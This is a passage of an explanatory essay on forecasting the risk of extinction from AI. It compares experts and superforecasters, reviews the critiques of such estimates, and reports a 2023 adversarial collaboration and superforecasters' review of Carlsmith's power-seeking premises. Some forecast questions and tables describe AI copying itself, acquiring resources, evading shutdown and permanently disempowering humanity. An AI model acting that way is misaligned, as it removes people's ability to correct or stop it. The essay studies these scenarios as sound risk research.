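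Karger thinks selection could instead have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they didn't think the risks were real. If both kinds of refusal were common, the tournament found a smaller gap than the one between all experts and all superforecasters.

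A few participants also questioned who counted as a superforecaster. One believed the organisers had classed him as one by mistake, and another had the impression that selection wasn't very strict. These are anonymous recollections, and a few mistakes among 89 people would barely affect a median.

### What happens when someone uses the numbers

Clancy needed estimates of biological risk to work out whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it could also let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. If the new dangers can't end civilisation, the benefits outweigh the harms in his model as long as yearly mortality rises by less than about 0.15 percentage points. The tournament's forecasts imply a much smaller rise, so the conclusion is the same whichever group he trusts.

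Once Clancy includes extinction, the choice between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts matters a great deal. In one version of the model, the experts' forecasts make faster science a bad idea for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth enormously more than that for faster science to be a bad idea. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. When asked which group people should use, Karger said they should be less confident in a conclusion that changes with the choice.

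## Experts against superforecasters on the tournament's resolved questions

The experts put the risk of extinction through AI at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so it would help to know which group forecasts better. By mid-2025 some of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on 38 of them, which covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute counts 172 questions in all, probably because it treats each date of a question separately.

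### How close the groups were

The questions used different units, such as dollars per kilogram of hydrogen and percentage scores on a test. To compare people across all the questions, the institute expressed differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average did better than about 84% of the group.

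The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate. If scores followed a bell curve, a typical member of the most accurate group would be at about the 57th percentile of the least accurate group. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost identical scores, and the differences were not statistically significant.

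This doesn't prove that the groups are equally good. Even if all 89 superforecasters and 80 experts had answered every question, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.3 standard deviations either way. A true lead of nearly half a standard deviation would therefore fit the data, but a much larger one would not.

On the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The public's estimate of extinction risk had nonetheless been similar to the experts'. The dozens of hours that participants spent on the tournament may explain part of their lead.

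Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. On these questions, combining many forecasts therefore mattered far more than picking the right kind of forecaster.

### Two rules that need no knowledge

The institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

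The institute attributes this result to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For an unlikely event, the no-change rule amounts to a forecast of 0%, which gets a perfect Brier score if the event doesn't happen. A person who said 3% gets a small penalty even if 3% was the better judgment.

The success of these rules reflects poorly on people who spent months on their forecasts, but it is no guide to forecasting extinction, because the no-change rule would always predict that extinction won't happen.

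### AI moved faster than expected and climate technology slower

The groups differed more on particular subjects than in their overall scores. The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
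| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Progress surprised the experts too, since on average they had given these outcomes only about a 25% chance. But their probabilities were consistently two to four times as high as the superforecasters'.

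How much this favours the experts depends on how independent the four questions are. If they were fully independent, multiplying the ratios would give evidence of about 65 to 1 for the experts' view of AI progress. But all four outcomes reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so anyone who foresaw it would have done well on every question. If the four count as a single test, the evidence is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

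Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

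In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate in the field that was speeding up and less accurate in the one that had stalled. If that pattern is general, the two groups may have performed about equally overall only because opposite errors cancelled out, and a different mix of questions would have changed which group did better. This explanation is a guess based on six questions, but it fits the results better than the idea that one group knows more about the future.

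### Steinhardt's contest

The surprise on MATH and MMLU had a precedent. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the MATH test, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt reports the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

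The best system scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Systems also improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than forecast at classifying images altered to fool them.

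Such a comparison can depend on the timing of a single result. The record-breaking MATH result, from a model called Minerva, came out on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the same forecasters would have looked much better.

Other factors may also have contributed to the error, such as an interface that limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety used a tool without that limit and still gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

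Steinhardt thought at the time that AI researchers would have done even worse, though his evidence was mostly anecdotal. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do, and he himself had considered the forecasters' predictions aggressive.

A year later he changed his mind. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters on MATH and MMLU, and put the Hypermind forecasters last. The 2024 results that the tournament had asked about weren't yet known, so he used the latest forecast from the public platform Metaculus instead. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. On MMLU the figures were 50% and 30%. By this measure, both groups had been too sure of their upper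 limits, the superforecasters more so. When the institute later scored the forecasts against actual outcomes, the groups ranked in the same order.

Steinhardt suggests two reasons for the reversal. Experts who agree to register forecasts may be better at forecasting than their colleagues. Also, the opinions he had in mind the year before came from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament's experts wrote down numbers and had some money at stake. If he is right about the second reason, the same specialist can forecast poorly in conversation and decently in a tournament, and part of what people call expertise depends on how the forecast is elicited.

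Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from knowing recent news. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score for 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3% at around the time those forecasts were due. Specialists were more likely to have heard about that result. Superforecasters raised their estimates in the later stages, so this kind of knowledge can pass between groups. The longer-range disagreement about extinction persisted through months of shared discussion, so it must have some other source.

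Forecasters underestimated AI progress by less in 2025 than they had on MATH in 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, against a result of 40.7%. The median was about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Errors of this size don't justify doubling every forecast of AI progress.

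### What each group contributes

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) reviewed the studies behind the common belief that superforecasters beat experts. They found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but surprisingly little that they beat experts, including for the popular claim that they outdo intelligence analysts who have access to secrets. The 30% figure usually cited for that claim comes from comparing the analysts' prediction market with the pooled forecasts of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The two sides also used different methods to combine their answers.

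The tournament's resolved questions agree with the review on experts but not on simple models, which the superforecasters in it failed to beat.

The argument for asking specialists is that they know how things work, so they can name the steps that would have to happen, notice when one has happened, and recognise when an old trend is about to break. Steinhardt reasoned this way in July 2022, when he predicted the MATH score for the following June by listing the improvements he expected, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimating what each would add. The result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. Because he had given his reasons and not just a probability, he could check them afterwards. He found that most of the improvements on his list had happened, but that he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data as well.

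Superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened. They also have less at stake, because their careers don't depend on whether a technology turns out to be important. People who expect a field to change the world have a good reason to enter it, so its specialists will tend to expect more from it than outsiders do. The forecasts of climate technology seem to be an example.

Clancy cites two further pieces of evidence for his preference for superforecasters. In a 2023 survey by Rhys, people forecast the effects of economic development programmes two to nine years after the programmes began, and superforecasters were better than academics at giving ranges that contained the results. In a 2014 project led by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts overestimated how many biological attacks would take place between 2013 and 2022. Clancy calls this evidence scant. Ackerman's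 project also asked only specialists, so it doesn't show that superforecasters would have done better.

According to the research summary in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field, and people who forecast superbly in one domain don't necessarily do so in another. For extinction through AI, a designer would want specialists to explain how it could happen and generalists to ask how often such mechanisms have worked out as predicted. The 2022 tournament tried this combination, and the two groups' estimates still ended a factor of eight apart.

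### Why accuracy didn't settle the argument about extinction

The institute also divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and compared their views on risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants, whichever group they belonged to, had given much lower estimates of extinction than the rest, there would be some reason to trust the low estimates. As it is, the participants' records don't help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

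A near-zero correlation can mean that skilled forecasters disagree about extinction as much as everyone else, or that 38 questions measured skill badly. Scores for the probability forecasts that Zhu and colleagues studied had a correlation of 0.26 between surveys. If the tournament's scores were equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear in the data as about 0.15, roughly the smallest correlation distinguishable from chance in a sample of 169 people.

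The effective number of questions was also smaller than 38. Outcomes on the AI questions largely moved together, and careful forecasters score almost the same on questions about attacks or explosions that never happened. The data are therefore evidence against a strong link between accuracy and beliefs about extinction, but a modest link in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

Skill at predicting other people's forecasts had looked more informative, because participants who had it tended to give lower estimates of risk in the tournament. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a later survey that asked experts about computer systems capable of having experiences, found little evidence of a similar pattern. It tested about 50 correlations between respondents' skill at predicting their peers' answers and their own answers to other questions. Four were statistically significant,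 when chance alone would produce two or three. According to the survey's report, respondents who predicted their peers well may also just have guessed who else was in the sample.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Questions like this can provide strong evidence against the sceptics but very little for them. If Bostrom has affirmed it, the outcome will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought that result more likely.

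### No reference class, no theory, no track record

Some critics think choosing between the groups is a mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and reissued the essay in 2026, adding that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They object to governments using such estimates, but not to forecasting in general or to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

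Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of an estimate in three ways. The forecaster can point to a reference class, a set of similar past events, as a car insurer does with earlier accidents, or can derive the estimate from a theory. Estimates of asteroid risk do both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. A forecaster who can do neither must ask to be trusted because of a good forecasting record.

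The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that none of the candidate reference classes for AI risk is useful. The extinction of other animals and the industrial revolution give no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Titotal adds that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk, but would describe today's technology and not the future systems that people worry about.

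The tournament's results support this part of the critique, since the two groups agreed about natural disasters, for which there is a record. On AI, the experts disagreed widely even among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more.

In their argument about track records, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always states the true probability of an event, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each person forecasts a different set of events. They calculate that reliably detecting the first person's better judgment would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

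These numbers are so large because the two people answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions, and these two forecasters would then differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. About a thousand such questions would give the better forecaster roughly a 95% chance of the better score under either rule. Identifying the better forecaster this way is therefore hard but not unrealistic, and a researcher could make it easier by asking only about rare events. Even then, skill at forecasting rare floods or plane crashes may not carry over to extinction.

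They also suspect that the estimates are too high, both because of selection and because the logarithmic score's penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited. They say a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the high end to be safe. This is only half right. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001% or 2% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 1%. That is close to the middle of the range on a percentage scale, and it is the correct overall probability given the forecaster's beliefs, so the score has not inflated the estimate.

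Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who insists on using the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because past research shows that domain experts perform worse. They wrote this before the 38 questions were scored. The two groups scored about equally well, so this is now the weakest part of the essay, but the rest of their case doesn't depend on it. If anything, the result makes it harder to say which group's record deserves trust.

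### Probabilities that nobody states

The most direct reply came from Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and, before that, at the Forecasting Research Institute. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024), she argues that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would be worthwhile "even if the risk is negligible" and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Both are claims about probability, and readers will interpret a word like "negligible" very differently.

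A policy decision can depend on the probability of extinction even if no one states it. Suppose a restriction on AI would do as much harm as 10 million deaths and would cut the risk of AI killing all 8 billion people by a tenth. Judged by expected deaths alone, the restriction is worthwhile only if that risk is above 1.25%, so a government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower. The threshold in this invented example happens to lie between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'.

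Hickman also thinks that numbers help people find out where they disagree. She imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. She did not intend it, but these three numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated estimate. No one could have spotted the inconsistency if the person had only said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more concerned".

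Her other example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators published confident articles on both sides. She compares this to AI risk, where forecasters can also update as evidence arrives. But the war began within two weeks of the 11 February forecast, so people could soon see that the updates had gone in the right direction. Estimates of extinction by 2100 can change for decades without any such check.

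Hickman argues convincingly that numbers expose contradictions and vague language, but a probability can be explicit and consistent and still be badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly demand legitimacy. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 3% isn't such a reason. They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, and favour policies that do some good whatever the risk is. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make things worse. The reader added that a policy designed to suit a range of estimates should also work if the risk is at the high end of that range.

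Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two sides in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised. The report is about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, not about extinction. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are reliable. But they want governments to use AI forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that an official given only a probability, such as 20%, learns little about whether a given policy would change it, and they recommend asking for forecasts that assume one policy or another.

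## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In 2022, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction through AI still differed by a factor of eight after months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a design meant to find the source of a disagreement rather than average over it. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, with eleven "concerned" participants and eleven sceptics.

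### Chosen to disagree

The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had stood out for their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, recommended many of them. The organisers wanted concerned participants who would probably put the risk above 10% and could argue clearly for their view.

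The medians therefore describe two hand-picked groups, not superforecasters and experts in general. The sceptics' starting median was 0.10%, about a quarter of the superforecasters' figure in the tournament. The concerned group's was 25%, eight times the AI experts' figure. Much of the 250-fold gap between the two groups came from how they were recruited.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over a large and productive population would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't die out immediately. The same change of mind might not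 have lowered their answer in the AI Impacts surveys, which also ask about permanent disempowerment.

Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On each call, they summarised the other person's view and then looked for cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change their view of the long-run risk. The institute asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour, regardless of accuracy.

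The median sceptic worked 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had a reading list on the case for concern, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. The study was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would accept the case for concern than of whether concerned people would accept the case against it.

### Two months later

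| Risk of existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median, before and after | 25%; 20% | 0.10%; 0.12% |
| Mean, before and after | 28.4%; 23.8% | 0.54%; 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The two groups' forecasts didn't overlap at the start or at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, so these three were reacting to the news rather than to the sceptics. Among the sceptics, the median rose while the mean fell, and one forecast rose a thousandfold because the participant corrected a typo in the original.

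Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap, because each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

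The groups still disagreed when the question allowed for survivors. Their median probabilities of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%.

### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about severe harm from AI over a much longer period. Severe harm meant extinction, a population less than half its 2023 level, or the median person rating their life below 4 out of 10.

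| Severe harm from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The groups' totals are close, but they cover a wider range of harms and a longer period than the original question. Widening the definition of harm while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to under 5, and extending the period then reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10.

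The sceptics' 7.6% also mostly reflects outcomes in which people survive but live badly. Their medians for the three ways AI might cause extinction by 2100 add up to about 0.06%. The groups may agree that the chance of AI eventually doing severe harm is below half, but this doesn't show that they agree about extinction, even in the long run.

### How to score a crux

A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, gives some event a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and would put the risk at 30% if it happened. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances. If *r* is the risk when the event doesn't happen, then

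$$0.20=0.30\times0.30+0.70\times r$$

so *r* is 0.11/0.70, or 15.7%. The organisers asked participants only for the risk if the event happened and worked out the other figure in this way.

A forecaster's expected rise and fall should cancel out. A 30% chance of going up 10 points balances a 70% chance of going down 4.3, because each averages to about 3 points. Forecasters who expect their forecast to move in one direction should already have moved it. One sceptic had guessed that there was a 50% chance they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They noticed this problem during a call and decided to raise their forecast tenfold.

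The score must therefore measure the size of the change and ignore its direction. Rosenberg and colleagues call their measure the value of information and define it as the expected improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score. If the risk moves from *p* to *q*, the improvement is

$$D(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

and in the example the crux is worth

$$0.3\,D(0.30,\,0.20)+0.7\,D(0.157,\,0.20)\approx0.0127$$

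nats. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.50 nats to the same person, so this crux is worth 2.5% of an oracle. That may sound poor, but it would have matched the best question the study found for the concerned group by 2030.

Because sceptics start with low estimates, they can't consistently expect them to change as much as people with higher estimates can. For example, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%.

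### The best questions they found

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. Each table cell gives the median chance of the event, then the median risk of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't. The three medians may come from different people, so they needn't fit the equation above.

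| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20%; 6%; 32% | 3%; 0.1%; 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30%; 28%; 17% | 5%; 1%; 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%; 25%; 23% | 1%; 1%; 0.1% |
| Major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5%; 40%; 19% | 2%; 0.2%; 0.12% |
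| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25%; 25%; 25% | 10%; 0.1%; 0.1% |

Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most if alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, changed their views. The sceptics would learn most from a change among superforecasters, and the median sceptic would learn nothing from a change among alignment researchers. Participants probably meant that if people they trusted changed their minds, they would infer that something important had happened, not that they would simply follow the crowd.

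These questions are informative but do little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides. To find questions that would reduce it, the study scored each question for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting.

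For example, a participant under the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and another, under the alias Yael, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds these abilities, the gap grows to 30.3 points, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 19.2. Blake thought there was a 15% chance of the finding and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance, and the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is then 21.7 points, about one point smaller than before. The published figure for this pair, which uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement, is a reduction of 5.35%.

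Even this small gain depends on whose probability you use. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, but 20.9 with Blake's 15%. The question is expected to bring them closer only because Yael thinks the finding is more likely than Blake does, and the gap will shrink only if the finding doesn't occur.

The METR question runs to the end of 2030, so a "yes" could come before then but a "no" can't. An early "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart. It would greatly reduce the ratio between the group medians, because the sceptics' median would rise to 1%, but would hardly change the gap in percentage points. A "yes" could also be disputed, because the evaluators set the standard of proof. One sceptic pointed out that an AI system might only barely have all three abilities.

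Some popular topics were poor cruxes. In both groups, the median participant would learn nothing about the risk from US economic growth of 4% a year or from a law requiring tests before AI systems are released. Ten participants said world economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would do neither. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

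The answers themselves may also be unreliable. One question was about two AI disasters, the second at least ten times as large as the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said these disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Each group had eleven people, so the ranking of most cruxes is also largely noise, though the top few held up when the researchers resampled the data.

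### From single questions to a tree

The study scored each crux separately, and the scores can't simply be added. An AI system that can copy itself is probably more likely in a world where AI also writes and releases better AI, so once forecasters know the first has happened, learning that the second has too may add little information.

The institute's conditional-trees project addresses this problem by using AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Each branch of the tree represents an answer to a question, and the next forecast on that branch assumes that answer. The adversarial collaboration drew on questions its experts had proposed.

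In the example above, the risk is 30% if the first event happens. Suppose a second event then has a 50% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 45%. If it doesn't happen, the risk must fall to 15%, slightly below what it would be if the first event had never happened. A list of separate cruxes would miss this, because it would show only that the first event raises the risk.

But a tree that combines ten yes-or-no questions in every possible way has 1,024 paths, so the designer has to choose a few questions that matter. With each further branch, forecasters also have to judge a more specific imagined future, and there is little evidence that people are accurate or consistent even when the imagined future is simpler.

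### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories of the future usually fail, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

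Teshi, a concerned participant, described how the two sides calculate risk differently. Sceptics list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, so five steps at 50% each give about 3%. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, so five of those at 80% each give a 33% chance of survival and a 67% chance of catastrophe. None of the individual numbers looks extreme, and most of the difference comes from which outcome each side treats as the default. This argument was missing from the sceptics' summary, so the two sides may have understood each other less well than the study suggests.

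One reader of the institute's summary thought the burden of proof could explain the difference in style. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while concerned people need a longer argument to explain why the future will be different. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument for concern isn't good enough. This reply is less convincing because those forecasters and the specialists did about equally well on the tournament's resolved questions.

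A third reader argued that the difference shouldn't be called a worldview until someone checks whether people concerned about AI risk also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, it looks more like special pleading. The study can't settle this because its questions covered only AI.

The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that the groups expected AI to transform the world at different speeds. They gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and powerful systems that nobody deploys widely. This fits the sceptics'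 forecasts of severe harm, which rise after 2100 while the concerned group's fall. It explains less about extinction, because the long-range survey had no separate question about extinction after 2100.

### An hour with one speaker

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, but nobody was there to argue the sceptics' case as their own view.

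*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

Measured in odds, the audience's rise of six points in about an hour is similar to the sceptics' rise of 0.02 points in two months. The odds rose by a factor of 1.3 for the audience's mean and 1.2 for the sceptics' median, and fell by a factor of 1.3 for the concerned group's median. This comparison is crude because it compares a mean with medians, but it gives no reason to think the talk was far more persuasive than the collaboration.

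Prior knowledge seems to have mattered more. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Everyone in the collaboration had either forecast AI risk in the tournament or worked on related subjects, so they were more like the self-described experts.

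Some audience members may have raised their estimates because they felt this was expected after such a talk, although the survey was anonymous. No one surveyed them again weeks later, or randomly assigned half of them to hear a sceptic instead. Comparing the two halves would have shown whether newcomers respond to the case for concern in particular or to whichever speaker they hear first.

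## Forecasts in steps and under conditions: AI takeover, nuclear war and pandemics

In the adversarial collaboration, Teshi complained that sceptics get low numbers by listing the steps to extinction and multiplying their probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the risk from AI seriously, used the same method in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report breaks the question into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant them to have.

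Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, later asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate the same six probabilities. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compares their medians with his original figures. He is concerned with AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation.

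| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look worth using | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
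| Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters first worked alone and wrote reviews. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another. Other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023. The labels in the public spreadsheet of individual answers go up to at least AI expert 10 and non-expert 8, which suggests at least 18 people if the two groups are numbered separately. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, paid for the review.

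A single total would not have shown where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree. The superforecasters were about twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith on the first three premises, but their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it more likely than not that dangerous systems would be easier to build than safe ones, but gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would end with people permanently losing control.

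Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of philosophy or ethics, and says this makes him less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. If they had accepted his 95% for this premise, the product of their probabilities would have been 0.5%, and his estimate would have been ten times theirs instead of 25 times. The AI Impacts surveys avoid this step because they count permanent disempowerment whether or not respondents consider it a catastrophe.

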